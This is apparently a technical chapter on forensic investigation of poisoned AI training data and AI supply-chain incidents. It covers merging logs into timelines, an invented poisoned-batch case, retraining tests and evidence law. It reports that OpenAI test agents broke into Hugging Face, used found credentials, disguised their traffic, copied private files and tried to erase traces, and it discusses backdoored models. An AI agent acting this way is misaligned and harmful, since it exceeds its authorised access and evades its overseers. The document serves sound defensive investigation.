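If an owner discovers that a signing key was stolen, the investigator needs the earliest date on which the thief could have had it. Any signature made with the key since then may be the thief's, including those on routine entries that nobody has questioned.

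## Combining logs from several systems into one timeline

Even an intact log covers only part of an incident. The portal that received a data file, the job that cleaned it and the registry that released the finished model keep separate logs, with different clocks, formats and names. To combine them, an investigator collects the logs, converts their times to one standard, estimates each clock's error, links entries about the same file or job, puts the entries in order and marks the gaps.

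### Collecting logs and converting their times

The investigator first notes which period each log covers and what its timestamps refer to. A scheduler may log when somebody submits a job, when the job starts or when it ends, and on a busy cluster these can be days apart. Systems that gather logs in one place usually add an arrival time, which can be hours later than the event if the network was down. The timeline should use the time of the event, but the arrival time is worth keeping because it comes from a second clock.

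The investigator then converts every time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time. Local times can be ambiguous, because two entries an hour apart can both read 01:30 when the clocks go back in autumn. Keeping the original time in its own column lets anyone find and undo a wrong conversion. Precision also matters, because an entry logged as 14:31 could refer to any moment from 14:31:00 to 14:31:59.

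### Estimating each clock's error

Clock skew is the difference between two machines' clocks at the same moment. Most servers correct their clocks over the network and stay within a fraction of a second of UTC, but this correction can stop without anyone noticing. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or nearly a minute in a month. Checking a machine's clock today therefore does not show how wrong it was when the logs were written.

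Messages that two machines exchanged at the time are better evidence. Suppose machine A sent a request at 10:00:00 by its own clock, and machine B logged its arrival at 10:00:47. B replied at 10:00:48, and A logged the reply at 10:00:03. A message cannot arrive before it leaves, so B's clock was at most 47 seconds ahead of A's, and at least 45. In general, if A sends at a₁ and B receives at b₁, and B then sends at b₂ and A receives at a₂, the number of seconds θ by which B is ahead must satisfy

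b₂ − a₂ ≤ θ ≤ b₁ − a₁

The investigator can subtract 46 seconds from B's times to match A's clock, with an error of up to one second either way. More messages usually narrow the range of possible offsets. If two pairs of messages give ranges that do not overlap, B's clock changed relative to A's between them, and the investigator has to correct the two periods separately. If only the messages in one direction survive, they give either an upper or a lower limit on the offset, but not both.

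### Linking entries with join keys

A join key is a value that appears in two logs and so links their entries. SHA-256 digests are the best keys, and full commit IDs and randomly generated run numbers are nearly as good. Ordinary job numbers are weaker because a reinstalled scheduler may start again from 1, so the investigator should also match the system and the date. File names and account names are weaker still because people reuse and share them.

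Closeness in time is the weakest basis for linking two events. If a storage folder receives an upload every two minutes, any five-minute period will contain two or three uploads, so an investigator looking for one just before a suspicious job will almost certainly find it, even if the two are unrelated.

The same key can also look different across logs. One system writes a digest in capitals, another puts "sha256:" in front of it, and a third keeps only the first few characters. Shortened keys can be ambiguous. In a Git repository with a million objects, a seven-character abbreviation has about a 1 in 270 chance of matching another object.

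### Ordering events when the clocks cannot

Suppose one event has a corrected time of 14:00:10 and another 14:00:18, each accurate to within five seconds. The first could have happened as late as 14:00:15 and the second as early as 14:00:13, so we can't tell from the clocks which came first. Software that sorts by time will still order them, and a reader of the finished timeline may take that order as fact.

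In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Leslie Lamport described a way to order events without clocks. He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one. Sending a message happened before receiving it. If A happened before B, and B before C, then A happened before C. When no chain of these steps connects two events, neither could have affected the other, and Lamport calls them concurrent.

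Digests let investigators apply the second rule to files. If a training job's log contains a manifest's digest, the manifest was complete before the job wrote that entry, whatever the two clocks showed, because nobody could have known the digest earlier. This works only if the content was new, since the digest of a file that has been public for a year could appear in any two logs in either order.

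"Happened before" means only that one event could have influenced another. For example, a file that arrived before a training job started may not have affected that job.

### Marking the gaps

A period without entries can mean that nothing happened or that logging had stopped. Many systems write routine entries, such as a health check every minute, and if those are missing too, logging had stopped. Each gap should have its own line in the timeline, with its start, its end, the cause if known, and what the missing log would have recorded. Without that line, readers tend to assume that the events before the gap led directly to the events after it.

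### Event graphs and the dependency explosion

A long list of linked entries is easier to search as a graph. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for this. Files, datasets and models are "entities", jobs are "activities", and people, organisations and software can be "agents". An activity uses some entities and generates others, and an agent is responsible for it. Investigators can follow these links back from a model to the files, jobs and accounts involved in making it, or forward from a poisoned file to the models that were built with it.

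Samuel King and Peter Chen automated the backward search on a single computer in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003). Their system, BackTracker, logs events such as a program reading a file or starting another program. The investigator picks a suspicious file or program, and BackTracker reads the log backwards from that point to build a graph of whatever could have affected it. If a program wrote the suspicious file at 10:00, only what the program read before 10:00 could have affected what it wrote. An error in the order of events can therefore add an unrelated file to the graph or leave out one that did affect the suspicious file.

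These graphs can quickly become useless because nearly everything appears connected to everything else, a problem researchers call the dependency explosion. Suppose a cleaning service runs for a month, reads 50,000 files and writes a cleaned copy of each. The operating system's log shows only that one program read and wrote all of them, so to avoid missing a real link, the graph has to link each cleaned file to every file the program had read by then. That produces about 1.25 billion links, of which 50,000 are real.

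The best remedy is to log each item separately, as in an ingestion manifest that records the parent of every cleaned text. Investigators can also leave out files that almost every program reads. This is risky because it could exclude a component cache shared by many builds, and the TanStack attackers hid their code in such a cache.

Logging cannot divide a training run in this way, because every document affects the weights. Investigators have to use poison traceback to identify the few documents that mattered before the event graph can help show how they arrived.

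### An invented case: the poisoned batch

In this invented case, a company trains a customer-service model on conversations it buys from a supplier. In April 2026, users find that an odd phrase makes the model send customers to a fake refund page. Investigators trace this behavior to 300 conversations in a file called batch 19, which arrived through the supplier's account on 9 March. The supplier says the file was clean.

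The company also finds that an engineer's relabelling job ran about half an hour after the upload. The job was supposed to correct labels in batch 18, but it had permission to change batch 19 too. The engineer had set it to start as soon as the day's manifest was ready. So either the file was already poisoned when it arrived, or the relabelling job added the poison.

Five logs survive.

| Log | Clock compared with UTC | Error left after correction |
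|---|---|---|
| Upload portal | US Eastern time, 3 seconds fast | ±2 seconds |
| Ingest server | 95 seconds slow | ±20 seconds |
| Git server | Correct | ±1 second |
| Cluster scheduler | 12 seconds fast | ±15 seconds |
| Model registry | Correct | ±1 second |

The missing log is the storage folder's access log, which nobody had switched on. It would have listed every write to batch 19.

The next table sorts the events by corrected time. The four-character codes are shortened digests, except for f3a9, which is a shortened commit ID.

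| Log | Time in the log | Corrected time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | 9 March, 10:02:14 | 14:02:11 | Supplier's account uploads batch 19, 48,112,640 bytes |
| Scheduler | 9 March, 14:31:22 | 14:31:10 | Relabelling job 5127 starts, with manifest 6e02 as input |
| Ingest server | 9 March, 14:29:41 | 14:31:16 | Job 880 reads batch 19 and records digest d71c |
| Ingest server | 9 March, 14:29:44 | 14:31:19 | Job 880 finishes the manifest, digest 6e02 |
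| Scheduler | 9 March, 14:44:03 | 14:43:51 | Relabelling job 5127 ends |
| Git server | 10 March, 09:15:30 | 09:15:30 | A merge adds manifest 6e02 to the training settings in commit f3a9 |
| Scheduler | 10 March, 09:20:12 | 09:20:00 | Training job 5160 starts from f3a9 and reads batch 19, digest d71c |
| Scheduler | 12 March, 03:12:52 | 03:12:40 | Job 5160 saves its final weights, digest 40bb |
| Registry | 12 March, 03:14:05 | 03:14:05 | Registry adds weights 40bb as version 31, from job 5160 |
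| Registry | 13 March, 10:31:47 | 10:31:47 | An engineer releases version 31 |

The portal's times need the most care. Daylight saving time had begun in the United States the day before, so Eastern time was four hours behind UTC. An investigator who used the five-hour winter difference would put the upload at 15:02, about half an hour after job 880 read the file. Investigators often first notice a wrong conversion when it puts events in an impossible order like this.

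The training job read the file with digest d71c. The poisoned copy of batch 19 still in storage has the same digest, so this is the file the model trained on. The digest of the weights the job saved matches the version that the company released.

The timestamps are too imprecise to show whether the relabelling job started before job 880 read batch 19. Sorting by time puts the relabelling job first by six seconds, which raises the suspicion that it changed the file before job 880 recorded the digest. But the relabelling job could have started at any time from 14:30:55 to 14:31:25, and job 880 could have read the file at any time from 14:30:56 to 14:31:36. The relabelling job could therefore have had up to 41 seconds to poison the file before job 880 read it, or it could have started after job 880 had read it.

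The relabelling job started after job 880 had read batch 19, because the entry for the relabelling job's start includes the digest of job 880's manifest, 6e02. Nobody could have known that digest until job 880 finished the manifest, and it had to read batch 19 first. Since job 880 had already recorded the poisoned file's digest, the relabelling job did not add the poison. The manifest digest in the start entry also means that the relabelling job cannot have started before 14:30:59 and that job 880 cannot have finished the manifest after 14:31:25.

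That leaves 29 minutes between the upload and when the ingest job read the file. The portal recorded the file's name and size but no digest, so without the access log, investigators can't rule out that someone replaced batch 19 during that time. The poisoned file is exactly the size the portal recorded, which makes a replacement less likely. This isn't strong evidence, though, because someone hiding a swap could have cut or padded the text to match.

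If a supplier's backup from before the upload has the digest d71c, the poison was in the file before it reached the company. A clean backup would be less conclusive, because the supplier could have kept a clean copy and uploaded a poisoned one. The logs identify only the supplier's account, so they do not show whether an employee or someone with a stolen password sent the file.

### Hugging Face's investigation of July 2026

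Hugging Face had to build a much larger timeline in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its production systems. The agents were running in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, and both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. They entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets and used credentials they found there to reach other parts of the network. The intrusion was not a known poisoning, but Hugging Face's investigators had to find out whether the agents had altered any of the models and datasets it hosts, because many developers train on them.

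Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary at length. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

Most of the timeline came from the attacker's records. The agents had used an outside machine as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators matched those logs to entries from the company's dataset processors and API. Actions that appear in both sets are well supported, because different parties controlled the machines that recorded them. If an action appears only in the agents' logs, the agents may have tried it and failed.

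The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Hugging Face's animated replay of the intrusion gives the exact total as 17,613, but Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the report by the company noze, show that 44 per cent of the actions took place on 11 July alone.

Hugging Face used AI models to go through the logs, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Other investigators would do well to choose and test such a model before they need one. They should also have it cite the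 original log lines for every event it reconstructs, so that a person can catch events it misread or made up.

The models also helped with decoding, since the agents had disguised much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after decoding. A disguised credential does not match its plain form, so software that looks for join keys will miss it. If a search for a credential finds nothing, the investigator still has to check whether the logs contain it in another form.

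Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion while it was happening. noze says the alerts were not given a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, linking such alerts eventually exposed the break-in. These accounts can both be true, and in either case the company had much of the evidence before it assembled a timeline.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections that Hugging Face made to its published account as the investigation went on. Hugging Face at first gave the wrong duration, and later distinguished the four and a half days of recovered activity from the two and a half days inside its own systems. It also stopped calling the five customer datasets that the agents accessed answer keys, and said only that their names and files suggested a connection to the test. Dubach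 recommends labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. Dated corrections on a timeline show which version of the account an earlier decision relied on.

### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its site). It also said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The table lists the checks, as noze and Dubach describe them, and the main limit of each. Several of the limits come from a later OpenAI technical report.

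| Finding | Check | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered published images or packages | Their digests match the expected ones | A change made before the build would also change the expected digest |
| Nobody made unauthorised changes to source code | Review of commits, branches and workflows | OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request |
| Agents read an internal database but did not write to it | Investigation of the affected machines | Covers only the machines that investigators examined |
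| Nobody copied that database in bulk | Network flow logs | These logs measure traffic, not content, and small transfers are easy to miss |
| Nobody tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces | No separate check in noze's summary | Agents held user credentials that could make changes |

The source-code finding is too broad as noze words it. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and triggered its automated tests. Somebody then closed the pull request and deleted the branch, and nothing was merged or released. Dubach's version fits this better because it says only that no unauthorised change shipped. People who download Hugging Face's software need that narrower finding, and the matching digests support it.

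According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied private files, one of them 731 megabytes, from the benchmark they were trying to solve. The database findings therefore do not mean that no private data left the company.

The finding about public models and datasets matters most to anyone worried about poisoned training data, but it has the least detailed support. It presumably means that Hugging Face saw no sign of agents altering content that other people rely on. It cannot mean that the agents wrote to no public dataset, because OpenAI says they put private data into public dataset repositories.

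On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. If an agent had used one of them to edit the owner's dataset, the change could be hard to spot because the commit would look like the owner's work. Hugging Face or the owners could check by listing every commit from those accounts during the period and having the owners identify which ones they made. Developers can also protect themselves by comparing the version they trained on with the last commit from before the intrusion and reading whatever changed.

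All these findings depend on how complete the recovered actions are. The agents' logs came from one outside machine, but OpenAI describes agents reaching Hugging Face by other routes as well. In September, outside researchers found more evidence in chains of public short links that the agents had created, which had stayed online for over two months. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the researchers followed the links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data.

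Hugging Face told the researchers that it already had this material, although it had not known about that list of links. This is reassuring, because a second source turned up nothing the company recognised as new. But only Hugging Face had both sets of records to compare, and the researchers found that agents had tried to delete traces of their work. Nobody can estimate the missing share from the totals, since a single action may have used many of the 80,000 pieces or none.

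For their outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They did not check which files had changed at Hugging Face.

### How two companies found they had the same case

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate what its agents had been doing inside its research systems, but it did not yet connect this with Hugging Face.

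Join keys, or identifiers found in both companies' records, connected OpenAI's findings to Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's internal package server.

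The three matches differ in strength. Some of the user credentials in this case were already visible online, and two unrelated attackers could have found the same ones, so OpenAI says that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating one incident. The match on the name of OpenAI's internal server is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use that name. Together, the server name and the shared account make coincidence very unlikely.

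The companies had been in touch three days before they made this comparison. Companies that suspect a common attacker can exchange digests of stolen credentials early, which lets them compare the credentials without revealing them. This is safe for long random credentials, which nobody can guess from a digest, but not for ordinary passwords.

Lining up the two companies' accounts still takes care. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a conference talk by OpenAI and put OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than the written report. Times can be harder to match than dates. noze puts the agents' administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI says what seems to be the same step happened "around midnight", but gives no time zone in that passage. The accounts are a little over an hour apart if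 OpenAI meant UTC, and more than eight hours apart if it meant California time. UTC is more plausible, but a joint timeline should mark this as an assumption.

### Reports of earlier activity in May

Hugging Face's timeline begins with the first action the company recovered, but the agents may have been active earlier. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI agents had taken over user accounts and tested the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, attributed the discovery to Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, who said that agents broke into two accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers.

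OpenAI's report had already described some activity in May. On 13 May, an agent used one exposed user credential to look for a file it needed for a task. On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials to create a repository, and one of them set up a small application on the site. The report does not mention malformed files on either date. In response to the new claims, OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May events in August and had privately told Hugging Face about what Wiedermann-Moeller found.

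According to 财联社, there was no evidence that the May attempts breached Hugging Face's systems, and neither the researchers nor OpenAI had found that they were part of the July intrusion. OpenAI ran the agents both times, but that does not link the two events, since it runs many separate training and test jobs. A join key that appears in both May and July, such as a credential, an account or the digest of one of the malformed files, would be better evidence.

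Whether anyone can still look for one depends on which logs survive. At a company that keeps logs for 90 days, entries from 13 May would have expired on 11 August, about a month before Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery. 财联社 reported that the attorneys general of 15 US states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident. More immediately, the owners of the affected accounts need to review every change to their models and datasets since 13 May, including those that appear under their own names.

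## What the evidence can prove about cause, person and intent

Readers of a finished timeline tend to treat several claims as one. For example, the accusation that a supplier poisoned a model contains six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Missing record that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A file changed | Digests of the same item from two dates | The earlier digest or copy |
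| It changed in a given period | The last record of the old content and the first record of the new, with reliable times | A reliable time for either end of the period |
| A particular account changed it | A storage access log, or the server's record of a push | The access log, if nobody switched it on or it has expired |
| The change caused the behaviour | Training runs with and without the changed data | The training data or settings |
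| A particular person did it | Login, device and network records for that session | The login records, especially if several people knew the password |
| That person meant harm | Messages, trial runs of the trigger, attempts to hide the change | The person's messages, or the record of what they had permission to do |

The claims are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to prove. The whole accusation can be weak even when the evidence for each claim is good. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the ones above it are true, the probability that all six are true is only about 53 per cent.

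An investigator can also prove a later claim without proving an earlier one. In the invented case of batch 19, the company cannot show whether anyone changed the file after the upload, because the portal recorded no digest, but it can still test whether the file caused the redirects to the fake refund page.

### Which questions existing methods can answer

For each forensic question, Staeves and colleagues gave one rating for obtaining the evidence and another for analysing it. They rated each task as possible with established techniques, with adapted techniques, or only with new ones. The table shows the ratings that matter most in a poisoning case.

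| Question | Obtaining the evidence | Analysing it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Established | Established |
| Who was accountable? | Established | Established |
| When did the abnormal behaviour first occur? | Established | Established |
| Did somebody replace the model during deployment? | Established | Established |
| What state was the data in on arrival, and how did it change later? | Established | Adapted |
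| How did an AI system that prepared the data change it? | Adapted | New |
| Did somebody change the training settings, and with what effect? | Established | New |
| How did the data affect the model? | Not applicable, since investigators already hold the evidence | New |

The rating for when abnormal behaviour began looks too generous for poisoning. Staeves and colleagues would date it from test results, user feedback and version history, which works when a model's failures are visible. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor, so those records may show only when somebody happened to use the trigger.

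The framework has had little testing. Staeves and colleagues derived it from published descriptions of how developers build AI systems, then applied it to one real case, the US investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence in the public file, more than 20 were governance records, such as policies on drivers' fatigue and phone use. The researchers checked whether their list of evidence covered what the crash investigators had found, but they did not check the ratings, which depend on their own judgement and which they expect to change as methods improve.

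Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and often to treat the model as a last resort because no reliable method exists for analysing it. This is hard to reconcile with the work of Shan and colleagues, which they do not cite. Shan and colleagues' traceback method had a precision above 98 per cent in all nine of their main tests. However, Staeves and colleagues give their lowest rating to questions that require predicting how data will affect a model, whereas traceback starts from an error that has already happened, which is an easier problem.

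The traceback figures, however, come from classifiers that the researchers poisoned themselves, with access to the whole training set. For a language model trained on web text, Staeves and colleagues are probably right about what will count as proof. Their advice works less well for finding suspect documents, because a manifest of 155 million documents doesn't show which 250 to read. An investigator can first use the model to find suspect documents, then base the final report on retraining tests and ordinary records.

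### Whether the AI system caused the harm

To show that poisoned data caused harm, an investigator must establish that the data changed the model's behaviour and that this behaviour led to the harm. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) concentrates on the link between the system and the harm. It covers whether an AI system caused an incident and, if so, what triggered the system's action.

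One of their examples is a drone that films football matches and is meant to follow the referee. An attacker has trained part of its vision system to recognise one player by her shirt number. The drone drops on her when she comes near the sideline, so that the attack looks like an accident. The investigator has the drone and can observe activity inside its neural network, but has neither the source code nor the training data. The players can re-enact the scene to provide similar footage. The investigator then checks whether the network has learned to recognise the victim, which it doesn't need to do to follow the referee.

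Schneider and Breitinger also compare the suspect with other models, by estimating how likely each is to make the decisions witnesses saw. Suppose the suspect drone dives at the player in 18 of 20 re-enactments, and ordinary drones do so in one of 20. The dive is then 18 times as likely from the suspect as from any one ordinary drone. If the suspect and one ordinary drone were over the pitch, and there is no other evidence, the probability that the suspect did it is 95 per cent. With 29 ordinary drones, it is 38 per cent. Schneider and Breitinger accept that such tests often yield only circumstantial evidence.

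They also suggest that training data alone might be enough to establish malicious intent. Their example is a self-driving car trained on a picture, labelled "accelerate", of a person on a crossing. One such picture proves little because a labeller could have clicked the wrong button, but three hundred of them, all showing people in the same unusual hat, would be much harder to explain as a mistake.

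### Testing the cause by retraining

The most direct way to find out whether suspect documents caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them. The investigator should first repeat the original run with those documents included. If the behaviour does not return, the recorded data or settings are probably incomplete, and retraining without the documents would not show whether they caused it.

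Replacing each suspect document with a clean one of the same length before retraining is better than deleting it, because deletion moves every later document up and changes the contents of most batches. A control run should replace the same number of documents, chosen at random. If the behaviour disappears in both runs, that is not evidence that the suspect documents caused it.

Training runs also vary by chance, so the investigator needs several with the suspect data and several without it. Suppose the investigator trains three models each way, using different random seeds, and only the three trained with the suspect data misbehave. If that data made no difference, the chance of the misbehaviour falling on exactly those three would be one in 20. With five models each way, it would be one in 252. All the models need the same test and, if they are language models, the same clean fine-tuning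 before that test.

If the investigator has found and removed only some of the poisoned documents, the rest may keep the backdoor working and make the removed ones seem harmless. A reverse test, which adds only the suspected documents to data known to be clean, catches this mistake.

| Without the suspects | With only the suspects added to clean data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour appears | The suspects caused it |
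| Behaviour remains | Behaviour appears | The suspects can cause it, but the dataset holds more poison |
| Behaviour disappears | No behaviour | The suspects work only in combination with other data |
| Behaviour remains | No behaviour | The suspects are probably innocent |

For a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, a team can run all these tests in full. Repeating pretraining takes far more computing, though the investigator can reduce this by starting from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the first suspect document. If that document came 60 per cent of the way through, each test repeats the last 40 per cent of training, and six tests use as much computing as 2.4 complete runs. Few companies would pay for that with a large model, so most investigators will have to test a smaller one. Those tests show what the documents can do, but an opponent may fairly object that they do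 not prove the documents had the same effect on the large model.

### Ruling out other explanations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. They list five plausible causes: a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted entry in the document store, malicious instructions in the assistant's input, a model update, and a weakness in the checks on what the assistant may do. Several could be true at once. For example, poisoned data may have made the assistant favour the product while a weak check let the payment through, in which case fixing either would have prevented the transaction.

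A bug can look very much like an attack. If a script reads labels from the wrong row, thousands of pictures will have false labels, just as in a dirty-label attack. A bug usually affects every supplier's files and starts with one version of the code, whereas poisoned data tends to come from a few sources and favour one outcome. Running the old and new versions of the script on the same raw files will show whether the code caused the false labels. The investigator still has to find out who changed the code and why, because an insider could have introduced the bug on purpose.

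Drift is a gradual decline in a model's performance, often because users have started asking about different things. To test for it, the investigator takes prompts from before the decline and runs them on the preserved weights. If the answers are as good as those in the old logs, the inputs have probably changed rather than the model. A provider's unannounced update can look like drift to a customer, who may have no earlier version to test.

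Retraining a model without the suspect files can show that they caused a backdoor, but not whether someone planted them. A web crawler might have collected backdoor examples that university researchers had published for study, and those files could give the model a working backdoor even though nobody had attacked the company. Investigators can look for evidence of intent in where the files came from. An openly labelled research archive suggests an accident, while the same text hidden in the code of 40 unrelated websites suggests a plan.

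Models also produce harmful answers without any attack or contamination. If an odd phrase appears in a few bad conversations, the investigator should try the same prompts with and without it. If 40 of 1,000 prompts get a dangerous answer with the phrase and 38 do without it, the phrase is not acting as a trigger and the model is simply unsafe. Trying the prompts on models trained on other data also helps, and Schneider and Breitinger do this with their drones.

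How firmly a report can exclude these alternatives depends on the investigator's access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect an investigator with the weights and training data to give a reproducible account of the cause, one with deployment logs to state probabilities, and one who can see only the model's answers to reach only low-confidence findings.

### From an account to a person

Investigators can trace an account name to a login session, and the session's records may identify a person. Suppose an engineer's account changes a dataset. The login records show that the session began with a password and a physical security key, on the engineer's usual laptop, from the engineer's home network. This is good evidence that the engineer made the change, but malware on the laptop could have left the same records, so investigators still have to examine the machine. If the change came from a rented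 server abroad through an access token, token theft is more likely, and the account name is very weak evidence of who made the change.

AI agents complicate this further. Staeves and colleagues consider established methods sufficient to find out what an agent did, but say that new methods are needed to link its actions to a user's input. Without that link, they write, nobody can attribute the agent's malicious action to a person. For example, a developer may have asked a coding agent to tidy up a dataset, and the agent may have added a poisoned source that it found in a web page's instructions. In the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators similarly traced the actions to OpenAI's agents but did not show that any person had wanted the break-in.

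### Intent

Investigators can seldom tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody caused it deliberately. Staeves and colleagues attribute this to how developers still train models, largely by trying different settings and keeping what works, so investigators cannot reliably infer intent from a particular choice.

Evidence of intent therefore usually comes from outside the model. The poisoned conversations in batch 19 sent customers to a fake refund page, and somebody had to register its address, build it and pay for hosting. If that happened a week before the upload, an accident is very unlikely. The company would then have strong evidence of a planned fraud even before it knew who was responsible, and the payment records might identify that person.

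An altered commit date or a deleted log may also be evidence of intent, because it can show that someone tried to hide a change. But developers also delete old files and rewrite commit histories for ordinary reasons. The investigator should also check whether the person had permission, because companies sometimes poison their own models to test their defences. A test file that accidentally ends up in the real dataset looks like sabotage.

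An admission may settle only part of a case. In the ByteDance dispute, the former intern has admitted only part of what former colleagues allege, and the reported court order concerned breach of contract. A company seeking contract damages may not need to prove that anyone meant harm, but a prosecutor often does. Investigators should ask the lawyers early which claims need to be proved.

### Evidence in US courts

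In US federal courts, a party that offers a log or dataset as evidence has to authenticate it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process that produced the record and show that the process gives accurate results. Critics object that this confuses authenticity with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the rules warned that repealing the provision could cause trouble for "simple machine-generated evidence".

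Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to establish authenticity with a written certificate instead of live testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a scheduler's log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of files and storage devices. For these, the certificate typically states that the copy has the same digest as the original, which is one reason to compute digests on the day of collection. The party using the certificate must notify the other side in advance. The certificate covers only authenticity, so the other side can still argue that the entries in a genuine log are false.

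An expert who explains what the records mean has to satisfy Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges may also consider whether anyone has tested and published the method, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists accept it.

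Poison traceback meets some of these standards better than others. Researchers have published it and measured its error rates, but those rates vary widely. Shan and colleagues' method was far less precise on Jia and colleagues' unbalanced dataset than in its original tests, and an opposing lawyer will ask which result applies to this case. The best answer is to test the method on the company's own data. The investigator plants harmless artificial poison in a copy of the training set, trains a model on it, runs the method and counts what it finds and misses. Retraining results are easier to defend because a jury can understand a comparison between models trained with and without the suspect files. Staeves and colleagues warn that methods for explaining a model's internal reasoning would be difficult to defend in court because nobody has quantified how uncertain the methods' results are.

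Rule 702 does not clearly cover AI output that reaches court without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and does not know how it works. A system administrator who ran a traceback program and read out its list of suspects would be in much the same position. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, which finds the existing rules mostly adequate apart from this gap. The article's title proposes a "hearsay solution", but the committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

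The committee itself proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standards of Rule 702. The first draft drew more than 70 written comments, and many commenters objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee put the proposal back for further study. The current draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

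Rule 707 is not in force, and courts may never use it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed and on a draft Rule 901(c) covering deepfakes. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Meanwhile, an investigator who uses AI to sort logs or find suspect documents should plan for an expert to explain the tool, and keep the original records so that the case does not depend on the tool's output.

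### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for keeping logs and reporting incidents, but most of the relevant rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

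| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and informs the provider of serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
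| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026, with the exception described below |

The 2027 date covers systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A customer-service model like the one in the batch 19 case would probably fall outside both groups.

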